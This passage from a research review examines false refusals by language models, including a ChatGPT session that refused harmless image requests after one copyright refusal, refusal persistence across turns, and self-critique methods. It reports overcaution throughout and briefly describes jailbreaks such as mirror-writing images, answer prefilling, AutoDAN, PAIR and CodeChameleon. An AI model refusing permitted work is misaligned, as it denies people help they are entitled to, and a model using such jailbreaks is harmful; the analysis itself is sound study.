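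The researchers attribute the instability of the refusal examples to their unfamiliarity, since the model would not have written those refusals itself. If they are right, other unfamiliar replies should cause similar collapses, but their own data count against this. On AgentHarm, stock agreement raised Qwen3-30B's safety from 63% to 82%, and random text raised it to 78%, though the model had written neither. Only the refusals lowered it, to 22%.

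Llama-3.1-8B gives another reason to doubt that unfamiliar wording caused the rise in false refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that when this model refuses without giving a reason, it typically writes "I can't fulfill that request." The wording of the refusals in the experiment was therefore probably familiar to it, yet its false refusals rose more than any other model's. A real refusal log would consist of the model's own words, so if unfamiliar wording were the cause, copying from the log would be safer than the experiment suggests, but the evidence doesn't support counting on that.

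The comparison is also confounded because the warm-up used ordinary requests and the refusal examples used harmful ones. Some of the apparent effect of refusals could therefore come from seeing 20 harmful requests in a row. The researchers did not run two conditions that would help to separate these effects. One would follow each harmful request with a refusal the model had actually written. The other would pair ordinary requests with refusals, as in a log of false refusals.

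The stock agreement comes closest to the missing case of false refusals, because it pairs an ordinary request with a reply that doesn't carry it out. It lowered API-Bank scores by an average of 13 points across the seven models, while refusals of harmful requests lowered them by 2.4. The models seem to have copied a reply more readily when the new task resembled the requests in the examples. A false refusal is a reply to an ordinary request, so it may well spread to other ordinary requests more than a correct refusal does. This evidence is indirect but consistent with the theory.

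A developer who mainly wants safety may not need example refusals. When the researchers instructed the agents to refuse harmful requests and also gave them 20 ordinary tasks, safety on SODA reached 79% to 95%, not far below the level reached with example refusals.

### A ChatGPT session that kept refusing

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the refusals into the context. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) examined what happened after a commercial system itself refused a request. DeVilling ran all 40 sessions by hand in the ChatGPT web interface on 14 November 2025, when it identified itself as GPT-5.1.

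Thirty of the sessions began with a watermarked photograph from a property listing and a request to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused. He then asked for a clean recreation of the room that did not copy the photograph, and ChatGPT also refused that. Next, he requested four unrelated images (a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup) and a short piece of Python code. The ten control sessions contained only the last five requests.

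ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 unrelated image requests in the sessions that began with the photograph, and none of the 40 in the control sessions. It wrote the Python code every time. The refusals became no less frequent over a session's few minutes, and ChatGPT responded normally in a new conversation.

Forty sessions is a small number, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. That holds even when counting whole sessions, since each of the 30 had at least three refusals and none of the ten controls had any. A more serious limit is that the controls had no uploaded image and no request to remove a watermark, so the photograph or the request could have caused the later refusals without any earlier refusal. A control session with an unmarked photograph and a permitted edit would have helped. One person also did all the testing, using one trigger and one version of ChatGPT.

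The internal cause is unknown. DeVilling suggests that the system may set a flag after a copyright violation and then block every image request until the conversation ends. Alternatively, a safety filter may read the whole conversation and mistakenly treat a request for a kitchen as another attempt to copy the photograph. In 13 of the 30 sessions, ChatGPT attributed the block to the earlier requests, and in one it wrote that the new request "should normally be safe". These explanations are weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason for a block even when the model did not make the block.

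In-context learning alone seems an unlikely explanation. One example refusal raised Llama-3.1-8B's false refusals by less than one percentage point, whereas after two refusals, ChatGPT refused 97% of image requests and no code requests. A separate filter on image requests would fit that pattern better. If there was such a filter, removing the earlier exchange from the conversation might have helped more than any reflection, although it would not clear a flag stored outside the conversation.

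### What a reason might change

Raw refusals can make a model safer against requests like the ones it refused, but they also tend to make it refuse more requests it should answer. Both effects vary so much in size between models that a developer would have to measure them on the specific model. Because the tests used refusals of harmful requests, they don't show how much damage an unsorted log would do.

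Adding a reason to each refusal could help the model infer which requests to refuse. "I can't help with that" could be read as a reason to refuse everything. If the refusal is instead "I can't send your savings to an account that the bank has flagged for fraud," the reason is specific to the flagged account, and the model has little reason to refuse to pay an electricity bill.

A mistaken reason included in a refusal could make the model less likely to refuse unrelated requests but more likely to refuse similar ones. If the refusal to the nurse includes the explanation that questions about maximum doses signal self-harm, the model has no reason to refuse a request to book a meeting. But it has an explicit reason to refuse the pharmacist, which a bare refusal would not have given it.

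The closest evidence is that Kim and Kim found an advantage for rationales without the stock apology. They required at least two sentences of explanation for every refusal in their data, but the requests were in fact harmful, so the result doesn't show what effect an unsound reason would have.

A direct test would show a model the same false refusals in three versions: alone, with a correct explanation of the mistake, and with the model's original mistaken reason. It would then count how often the model refused similar harmless requests and how often it refused unrelated ones. No published experiment appears to have done this.

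## How long refusing persists in a conversation

Researchers chose what went into the context in the experiments with example refusals, but in an ordinary chat a model's refusals accumulate there automatically because each reply stays in the conversation. After a model refuses once, it writes every later reply with that refusal in its context. If that makes another refusal more likely, one mistaken refusal can lead to several more.

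### Refusing and answering as a two-state chain

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this persistence with a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Here the two states are refusing and answering. Write a for the probability that a model refuses again after refusing, and b for the probability that it answers again after answering. The *transition matrix* holds all four possibilities:

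| | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Last reply was a refusal** | a | 1 − a |
| **Last reply was an answer** | 1 − b | b |

The *trace* of the matrix is the sum of its diagonal, a + b. If the last reply doesn't affect the next one, the model refuses with the same probability r in both rows. Then a = r and b = 1 − r, so the trace is 1. A trace above 1 means that each state is more likely to follow itself than to follow the other state.

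The trace also determines how fast the influence of a reply fades. The trace of any matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, and a transition matrix always has an eigenvalue of 1 because each row sums to 1. The second eigenvalue is therefore λ = a + b − 1 = a − (1 − b), which is the chance of a refusal after a refusal minus the chance of a refusal after an answer. Each turn multiplies this gap by λ, so after t turns it is λ to the power t.

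Simhi and colleagues tested the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each model and dataset, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns and counted how often each state followed the other. Two of the six datasets, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, consist of requests that safety-trained models mostly refuse. Refusal persisted more than the other behaviours, with average traces of 1.57 and 1.59, compared with 1.12 and 1.13 for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy (deferring to the user instead of the facts).

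On SORRY-Bench, a was 0.90 and b was 0.67. Three results follow:

- A run of refusals lasts 1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10 replies on average.
- In the long run, the model refuses (1 − b) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)] = 0.33 / 0.43, or about 77% of requests.
- The influence of a single reply decays as 0.57 to the power t.

| Turns later | Chance of refusal if the model refused | Chance of refusal if the model answered | Gap |
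|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 57 points |
| 2 | 84% | 52% | 32 points |
| 5 | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| 10 | 77% | 76% | under 1 point |

The first refusal in a run has almost no influence by the fifth turn. Runs of ten refusals can still occur because the model refuses most of these requests anyway. Even a model that had a 77% chance of refusing each request, regardless of its earlier replies, would produce runs of 4.3 refusals on average. Simhi and colleagues labelled 73% of replies as refusals, close to the predicted 77%.

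The refusal labels came from a broad phrase list that includes "don't" and "do not", so an answer with a warning in it could count as a refusal. A hand check of 900 replies across all the behaviours found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong on average, which is tolerable. Each refusal conversation also opened with a demonstration in which the reply was "I refuse to answer that question", so none had a neutral start. The researchers left GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 out of the refusal tests because of the providers' filters.

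### Does one refusal cause the next?

To imitate a conversation on one topic, Simhi and colleagues followed each question with the most similar one remaining. Questions about weapons therefore tend to come one after another. If earlier turns had no effect on a model's answers, it would still refuse several times in a row, because the requests it refuses are grouped together.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose three quarters of conversations are on a topic where the model refuses 95% of questions, the rest are on a topic where it refuses 20%, and no reply affects any other. Counting transitions across all the conversations gives a = 0.90 and b = 0.68, for a trace of 1.58. These are almost exactly the figures for SORRY-Bench. The real result may have arisen differently, but the trace alone can't rule out this explanation.

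When the researchers shuffled the questions, the refusal traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They concluded that carryover depends on a coherent topic. But shuffling also breaks up the clusters of harmful questions, which would lower the traces even without carryover. They also found that the most recent turn had the strongest influence. Carryover and clustering would both produce this result, since neighbouring questions were also the most alike.

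Simhi and colleagues address the problem more directly by comparing replies to the same question. They cut the pool to 200 questions so that each would recur in several conversations, then kept those that had followed both a refusal and an answer at least once. They ran this test only on Llama-3.1-8B. The two probabilities now added up to 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer. The model was therefore more likely to refuse the same question after a refusal than after an answer, by 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 5 on Do-Not-Answer, far less than the 57 points in the table above.

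The researchers call this direct evidence that earlier states shape later ones. It is better evidence than the trace, but they observed the preceding reply and did not control it, so something earlier in the conversation could have led the model to refuse both questions.

Another result shows that the history has some effect. The models always chose the most likely next word, so their replies did not vary by chance. Yet in the conversations ordered by similarity, Llama-3.1-8B refused some recurring questions in one conversation and answered them in another. This happened with about 10% of recurring questions from SORRY-Bench and 16% from Do-Not-Answer. Something earlier in the conversation determined whether the model refused these questions, though not necessarily a previous refusal.

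### The angle between refusing and answering

Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of persistence inside the models. Each layer of a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the first word or word fragment of each reply, separately for refusals and answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, depending on the model and dataset, and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across all 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles tended to go with higher traces (a rank correlation of 0.78). The researchers describe this as a "geometric trap" that confines the model to its current behaviour.

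The results from Simhi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the angle causes the persistence. Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but left the angles nearly unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B on SORRY-Bench, the angle even rose slightly, from 67 to 69 degrees. If the angle trapped models in one state, it should also be hard for them to move all the way to the other. But when models switched between refusing and answering on SORRY-Bench, their hidden states turned through 94% of the full angle on average. On TriviaQA, a hallucination test with little persistence, they turned through only about half. The angle probably reflects how distinctly a model represents refusing rather than how hard it is to stop. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish causation.

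Experiments with a preset conversation history avoid the clustering problem. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, prefilled refusals made most models refuse ordinary tasks more often, so refusals in the context can lead to later ones. But Jordan found that having answered a harmless question also made models less likely to comply with the next request, in all nine models tested. Some of the apparent carryover from refusals may therefore come from having any earlier exchange in the context.

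Two papers that don't deal with refusals find that models generally tend to repeat themselves. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that a model's final answer usually stays close to its preceding reply, even when that reply was wrong. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents in identical situations repeated themselves more when their context contained a longer history. The second comparison is more useful here because it holds the situation fixed.

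The evidence indicates that one refusal in a text conversation makes later refusals modestly more likely. A developer should still avoid counting ten refusals from one conversation as ten pieces of evidence, because all ten may come from the same misreading, whether the first refusal influenced the others or the user kept to one topic.

### What happens when the user explains

After a false refusal, a user can explain why they asked. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models then respond differently in *Useless but Safe?*. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then mentions a course in social media marketing.

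The benchmark contains 5,970 conversations, which the researchers ran on 14 models. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user's follow-up messages, following a fixed plan. In two thirds of the conversations, the user explained the harmless purpose at least once. In the rest, the user only objected, reworded the request or made remarks such as "I see, okay." The researchers scored the replies against a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They also had each model answer the request once with the purpose stated at the start.

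The table gives the share of the checklist that some of the models covered:

| Model | First reply | Single reply, purpose stated at the outset | Whole conversation, no explanation | Whole conversation, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% |
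| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 35.7% | 17.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% |

With an explanation, 13 of the 14 models covered more of the checklist over the whole conversation than in the single reply. Zheng and colleagues think this suggests that building up context over several turns can work better than stating the purpose at once. But the conversation score counts everything the model wrote over several replies, which gives it an advantage over the single-reply score.

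Scores for individual replies avoid that problem. From the second turn onwards, a typical reply covered about 32% of the checklist in conversations with an explanation and 17% in those without, so explaining the purpose nearly doubled coverage. Single replies with the purpose stated at the outset covered 53% on average across the 14 models. However, those replies answered the whole request, while later messages in a conversation often asked for only part of it or for nothing. The gap between 32% and 53% therefore doesn't measure how much the earlier refusal reduced coverage.

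A refusal need not last, as the conversations that began worst show most clearly. When the first reply covered none of the checklist, which the researchers classify as a hard refusal, models reached 48.4% coverage by the end if the user explained the purpose. Without an explanation, coverage stayed low. The researchers warn of "utility lock-in", in which a model rarely updates after an explanation, but their example, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from 29.6% to 66.3%. Llama 4 Maverick would be a better example, although it covered little even when given the purpose from the start.

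Coverage of the checklist also depended on the kind of message the user sent. When the user explained the purpose, replies covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average reply. Asking again with the purpose built into the question added 14.9 points. Challenging the refusal without new information lowered coverage by 7.1 points, and brief acknowledgements lowered it by 16.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat a user who pauses as suspicious. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" doesn't ask for anything, so the reply has little to add.

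Explanations also made replies somewhat riskier. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful, and used the highest score in each conversation. With explanations, this score averaged between 0.6 points (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 2.4 points (Qwen3-Next-80B) higher than the first reply's score, though every model's average stayed below 4. Part of the rise is automatic, because the worst of several replies can't score lower than the first. Stating the purpose without asking again raised the harm score by 0.32 points, compared with 0.84 points for including it in a new question.

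If the nurse replies that she is checking a patient's chart and the chatbot then gives the dose, the log contains both the refusal and the explanation that changed the chatbot's response. A model reflecting on both has more information than one reflecting on the refusal alone. The explanations in CarryOnBench were genuine by design, but a real user can invent one.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

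If an earlier refusal influences later replies, software could remove it from the context before the next reply. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested removing parts of the context, though they did not focus on refusals. They used real conversations about subjects such as coding, science and creative writing. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, the full conversation or one of four reduced versions, and had GPT-5 compare the replies.

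Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best and often beat keeping the full text. Keeping only the latest exchange was often about as good as keeping everything. Keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. The earlier replies in these tests came from the original logs. When the researchers used the tested model's own replies instead, leaving them out often did no harm.

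One reason so little text was enough is that 36.4% of users' messages made sense without any history. Another is context pollution, Huang and colleagues' term for a mistake or habit spreading from an earlier reply to later ones. In one example, a user asked for a different data analysis method, and the model kept a setting that belonged to the old one. Claude Haiku 4.5 found pollution in 104 of 729 replies from GPT-5.2 (14.3%). Models lost accuracy when the user revealed mathematics problems piece by piece, and removing the models' earlier replies recovered some of it.

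The researchers tested whether the content of the earlier replies caused the pollution, rather than just the length of the context. They took the 96 polluted cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers. This is strong evidence that content matters more than length. It would have been stronger if the researchers had also rerun the cases with the original replies in place, because some of the flagged cases might have disappeared by chance.

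For refusals, the placeholder version would delete the refusal but keep the user's original request and any explanation. This resembles the CarryOnBench condition where the user states the purpose at the start. Comparing the two on the same conversations would measure how much an earlier refusal keeps a model from helping after the user has explained, but no published experiment appears to have done this.

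Removing a correct refusal from the history could be dangerous, since a user with a harmful aim would get a fresh attempt each time. Agents can also become unsafe with their history intact. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long interactions and found that some unsafe outcomes came only after several safe steps.

A one-sentence summary would record the refusal without its wording. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model under test wrote the summaries itself, so a summary, like a reflection, could repeat the original mistake.

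## Whether a model can judge its own refusals

The model that writes a reflection on a refusal is usually the one that refused, so if nobody else checks the decision, it has to find its own mistake. Most experiments on this ability use mathematics or exam questions, where researchers know the right answer, and the results are mostly discouraging. Safety research has had more success, but it has mainly asked models to spot harmful answers, which is a different task from spotting needless refusals.

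### Draft, feedback, revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced the basic method of self-critique, Self-Refine, in 2023. One model does all the work, and its weights don't change:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt shows the model the request and the draft, and asks what is wrong with the draft and how to fix it.
3. A third prompt adds this feedback and asks for a revised version.

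The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing more to fix or reaches a set number of rounds.

In the nurse's case, the draft is the refusal. The model might point out in its feedback that the leaflet in the packet gives the maximum dose, and the revision would answer the question. But it might instead point out that the refusal was curt and should have mentioned a helpline, and then write a kinder refusal. The procedure includes no check on which feedback is right. Reflexion and Constitutional AI, which also rely on self-critique, have the same weakness.

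Early tests made self-correction look more effective than it was. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The models therefore revised only their wrong answers, so revision could not lower their accuracy. Without this help, the gains vanished and accuracy tended to fall.

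*Instruct-of-Reflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when GPT-3.5 revised its answers to two sets of school mathematics problems over several rounds. The model relied on its own criticism in one version and also saw feedback from a tool, such as a program that runs code, in the other. Accuracy rose steadily when the researchers counted only changes from wrong to right, but when they counted every change, it became unstable and fell by as much as 3.0%, even with the tool. The tool did make the revisions more reliable.

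### When a review does more harm than good

Whether a review helps depends on how often it corrects wrong decisions and how often it spoils right ones. Write a for the share of decisions that are right before the review, ρ for the share of wrong decisions that the review repairs, and σ for the share of right decisions that it spoils. The accuracy after the review is

a′ = a(1 − σ) + (1 − a)ρ

Accuracy therefore rises only if (1 − a)ρ is greater than aσ. Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 decisions right, and its review repairs 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones. The model gains 4.5 correct decisions and loses 8.5, so accuracy falls from 85% to 81%. The repair rate would have to exceed about 57% for the review to help.

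The more accurate the model already is, the harder this condition is to meet. If reflection spoils 10% of the correct answers, a model that starts at 50% accuracy needs to repair just over 10% of its mistakes to improve. A model that starts at 91% can't improve even if it repairs all its mistakes.

For refusals, a is the accuracy of whichever decisions the system sends for review, so it can vary widely. We can use the example chatbot from earlier, which refuses 95% of harmful requests and 3% of the rest, and assume that its reviews have the same repair and spoiling rates as above.

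| Decisions under review, out of 10,000 requests | Right | Wrong | Repaired (30%) | Spoiled (10%) | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, when 2% of requests are harmful | 190 | 294 | 88 | 19 | +69 |
| Refusals, when 50% of requests are harmful | 4,750 | 150 | 45 | 475 | −430 |
| Answers, when 2% of requests are harmful | 9,506 | 10 | 3 | 951 | −948 |

Even this careless reviewer improves the record of refusals on ordinary traffic, because most of those refusals were mistakes. But it does a lot of damage on a test set where half the prompts are attacks, and the most when it reviews the chatbot's answers on ordinary traffic, because it would create 951 false refusals to catch three harmful answers.

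Counting decisions this way treats all errors as equal. In the table's top row, the review lets the chatbot help 88 people whom it had wrongly turned away, but it also leads the chatbot to give 19 people something harmful. If one missed refusal does more harm than about 4.6 wrongful refusals, the review does more harm than good.

A model that finds a mistake in its algebra can still produce another wrong answer, but a model that recognises a false refusal has only one alternative, which is to help. Recognising the mistake is therefore enough to correct the decision, though the answer may still be poor. For the same reason, a model that reverses a correct refusal always ends up helping with a request it should have refused.

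### Second attempts that repeat the mistake

Liu and colleagues describe three ways in which repeated revision goes wrong. A *redundant* revision wastes time on an answer that was already right and stays right. *Drift* turns a right answer into a wrong one. A *stubborn* model keeps revising a wrong answer without correcting it. If a chatbot reviewed its refusals, drift would mean overturning a correct refusal, and stubbornness would mean upholding a false one. Stubbornness is the greater danger for the loop because the system would store a reflection that endorses the mistake.

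Whether stubbornness or instability is the main problem seems to depend on the model. When Liu and colleagues gave models tool feedback on one of the mathematics sets, GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 94.3% of the problems, while Llama 2 7B was unstable on 89%. Both models are old, but the contrast suggests that a stronger model's main failing may be stubbornness. Stable verdicts aren't necessarily correct, since a reviewer that approved every refusal would be perfectly stable.

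In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether models avoid a mistake after writing about it. They asked eight models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one question from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a published test item.

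Each model produced four questions per session, and three judge models checked them. The model then reflected on the questions that failed and tried again. Over 64 sessions, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. The gain was much larger when models could look for existing trick questions from outside the test (29% to 60%) than when they had to invent new ones (17% to 28%).

Much of this gain probably came from having another try. Asking a model to replace the failed questions without reflecting worked about as well as having it first write keywords or instructions for itself. Having it first explain the failure worked somewhat better overall, but for six of the eight models the advantage was not statistically clear. Models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better than the others.

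When a second attempt also failed, it failed for the same kind of reason as the first 85.4% of the time. A few kinds of failure were very common, so 74.7% would have matched even if the failures had fallen into categories at random, in proportion to how common each category was. The difference of about 11 percentage points is too large to be chance. In one session, o4-mini submitted a well-known puzzle about lily pads, wrongly claiming that it was not part of the test. After reflecting, it defended the choice and submitted the puzzle again. A model could likewise write a sensible-sounding reflection on the nurse's question and then refuse the pharmacist.

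The judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human readers (a Cohen's κ of 0.54), so the exact percentages are uncertain. The overall pass rates imply that the models repaired about 27% of their failures. For a model with 85% initial accuracy, a review with that repair rate would lower accuracy if it turned more than about 5% of the right decisions into wrong ones. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens, since only failed questions went through reflection.

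### Good feedback that models don't use

A model that keeps making a mistake may be unable to find it, or may be unable to act on a correct diagnosis. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility by supplying the diagnosis. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared it with the correct one and explained the error without revealing the final answer. The tested model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context.

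Jiang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All five improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Compared with an ideal model that used all the sound feedback, even the best models ended 15 to 25% lower on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8% lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The researchers had o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. On four test sets, o4-mini classified between 63% and 100% of these as failures to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures include AIME, which has only 30 problems, so they rest on few failures. On MMLU Pro, a broad exam-style test, about three in ten of the remaining errors came from bad feedback, even though the feedback model was given the correct answer.

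Models did not resist feedback more when they were more confident in their original answer. Generating 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped, but the models still fell short.

Detailed feedback was still far more useful than a verdict alone. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 percentage points more than with feedback that only marked its answer wrong. This suggests that a clinician who overturns the chatbot's refusal should record the reason as well as the verdict.

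The resistance may be weaker for refusals, since a model that accepts it should have answered can change its decision without solving anything new. In CarryOnBench, for instance, models gave much fuller replies once users explained their purpose. However, a user's explanation adds a fact about the situation, which may be easier to use than a criticism of the model's reasoning.

### Self-bias and shared blind spots

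*Self-bias* is a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues found it in all six models they tested, on translation, constrained writing and mathematical reasoning. Repeated self-refinement made the output more fluent but increased the bias. A model that reviewed its refusals several times might therefore rate them more highly without making better decisions.

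More recent evidence suggests that a model also has trouble judging mistakes it can't fix. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took o3's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and used Gemini 3 Flash to insert errors. One kind of error removes the condition from a database command, so that it deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. Models then tried to improve the flawed answers, with or without simulated user feedback.

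Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors unaided, 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong, and 95.6% when the feedback described the solution. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed fewer than half unaided and about 80% when the feedback described the solution. These repair rates are much higher than in the trick-question experiment, but Gemini 3 Flash was repairing errors it had planted itself, which may have made them easier to find. Since nearly every answer was flawed, the experiment also provides little evidence of how often a model would make a sound answer worse.

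One test of the models' judgement used pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the error. Gemini 3 Flash picked the fixed version in 87.7% of cases where it could correct the error unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. If the same holds for refusals, a model's judgement will be weakest on refusals that came from its own misreading, where the loop depends on it most.

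Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this. The table shows how often a judge preferred the revision that fixed the error, with ties counted as failures.

| Model that wrote both revisions | Judged by itself | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% | 54.6% |

The stronger judge helped the small model a lot but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the gap in ability between judge and model, because errors that were too hard for Gemini 3 Flash were also hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are Google models, so a judge from another company might have done better. These figures don't measure self-bias, since each pair of revisions came from a single model and the judge never compared its own revisions with a competitor's. They do suggest that a reviewer chosen to avoid self-bias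 can still miss the same errors as the original model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise the planted errors. When it compared o3's original answers with the flawed copies, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. It had trouble only after a model had rewritten both versions, and the researchers concluded that improvements in style influenced its choices. A reviewer with this weakness might approve the kinder refusal to the nurse because it reads better, even though it still doesn't answer her question.

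### Why safety checks work better

The safety results look very different. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked with models that read images and text. They trained the models to answer a request, check the answer against a safety policy and write a revised answer, which is the only one the user sees. GPT-5 drafted a policy for each category of harm, and people reviewed the drafts. A large model then produced 5,000 training examples, using the policies for the safety-related ones. The team fine-tuned the models on these examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

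One test used a jailbreak that puts a harmful request in mirror writing inside an image and presents it as a prop for a video game. Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded safely 6.5% of the time before training and 97.0% afterwards. To see how much of this improvement came from reflection, Weng and colleagues compared the trained model's initial answers with its revised ones. Averaged across the categories of harm, below 40% of the initial answers were safe, compared with over 90% of the revised ones. Training had therefore improved the initial answers too, but most of the gain came from the revision. The rewards used in training may have exaggerated the difference, because a safe revised answer received more than three times the reward of a safe initial one.

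Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, got large gains without retraining the model. They call their method Progressive Self-Reflection. It works on *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that a model produces one at a time:

1. After every 32 tokens, software adds a prompt that begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful."
2. The software compares how likely the model is to continue with "harmless" and with "harmful".
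3. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the model carries on as if nothing had happened.
4. If "harmful" is more likely, the software deletes the text back to the last point that passed the check. The model then tries again, or the software substitutes a safe reply.

The table shows attack success rates with no checks, with one check, and with checks throughout the reply. In the HEx-PHI test, the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, PAIR uses another model to keep rewording the request, and CodeChameleon disguises the request as encrypted code.

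| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B: none → one → throughout | Qwen2.5-7B: none → one → throughout |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 77.5% → 11.1% → 5.9% | 44.4% → 6.8% → 3.2% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% → 4.0% → 0.0% | 27.0% → 1.0% → 1.0% |
| PAIR | 28.6% → 26.5% → 18.4% | 36.7% → 25.5% → 20.4% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% → 92.3% → 60.5% | 93.3% → 67.6% → 30.2% |

For HEx-PHI and AutoDAN, a single check produced most of the improvement. A version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety fine-tuning also improved, from 89.4% to 5.5% on HEx-PHI, so the model could recognise much of its own harmful text without having learned to refuse. CodeChameleon remained a problem, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method catches only what the model recognises as harmful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same limit with planted errors.

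Weng and colleagues suggest that their method works because a written policy gives the model explicit criteria. That is plausible, but they did not test reflection without a policy, and Progressive Self-Reflection worked well with only the words "harmless" and "harmful". A written rule also isn't always enough, since the models in the trick-question experiment copied published items despite explicit instructions not to.

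A better explanation is that the answer usually contains what the model needs to judge it. The mirrored image hides the harmful request, but an answer that complies states it in plain text. The model can apply a rule against instructions for forging money just by reading what it wrote, but to apply a rule against copying test items, it has to remember which items exist. Correcting a harmful answer is also easy because almost any refusal will do, whereas a model that finds an error in a proof still has to find a correct one.

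### What a refusal leaves out

A false refusal lacks this advantage because a reply like "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful, so Progressive Self-Reflection would let it through. The method can replace an answer with a refusal but has no step that turns a refusal into an answer.

Think-Reflect-Revise could in principle correct a false refusal. Its policies list what the model may and must not provide, and its training gave no reward for simply refusing an ordinary question. But the safety reward depended only on whether each response was safe, so it did not penalize needless refusals, which are safe.

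The tests don't settle the question either. Weng and colleagues checked that their models could still handle mathematics problems and general questions about images, while Phan and colleagues used chat summaries, school mathematics and exam questions. A request to summarise a chat seldom sounds dangerous, so stable scores on such tests don't show how a model treats the nurse. XSTest or the hard subset of OR-Bench would be more informative. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their check could misclassify harmless text.

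If a safety check wrongly rejected even 1% of the illustrative chatbot's acceptable answers, it would create about 95 false refusals and could prevent at most ten missed refusals. That may be worthwhile where a single harmful answer could be disastrous, but results from attack benchmarks don't show this tradeoff.

To give the model something to judge, the system can have it write the answer it withheld, without showing it to the user, and then check that answer against the policy. Cui and colleagues used a similar method to recover some of OR-Bench's rejected prompts. For the nurse, the hidden draft would contain little more than the packet leaflet does, which is good evidence that refusing was unnecessary. But the same information would be dangerous for someone who had just said they wanted to die, so the reviewer needs to see the whole conversation as well as the draft. The system would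 also have to store hidden drafts securely, since some would be harmful.

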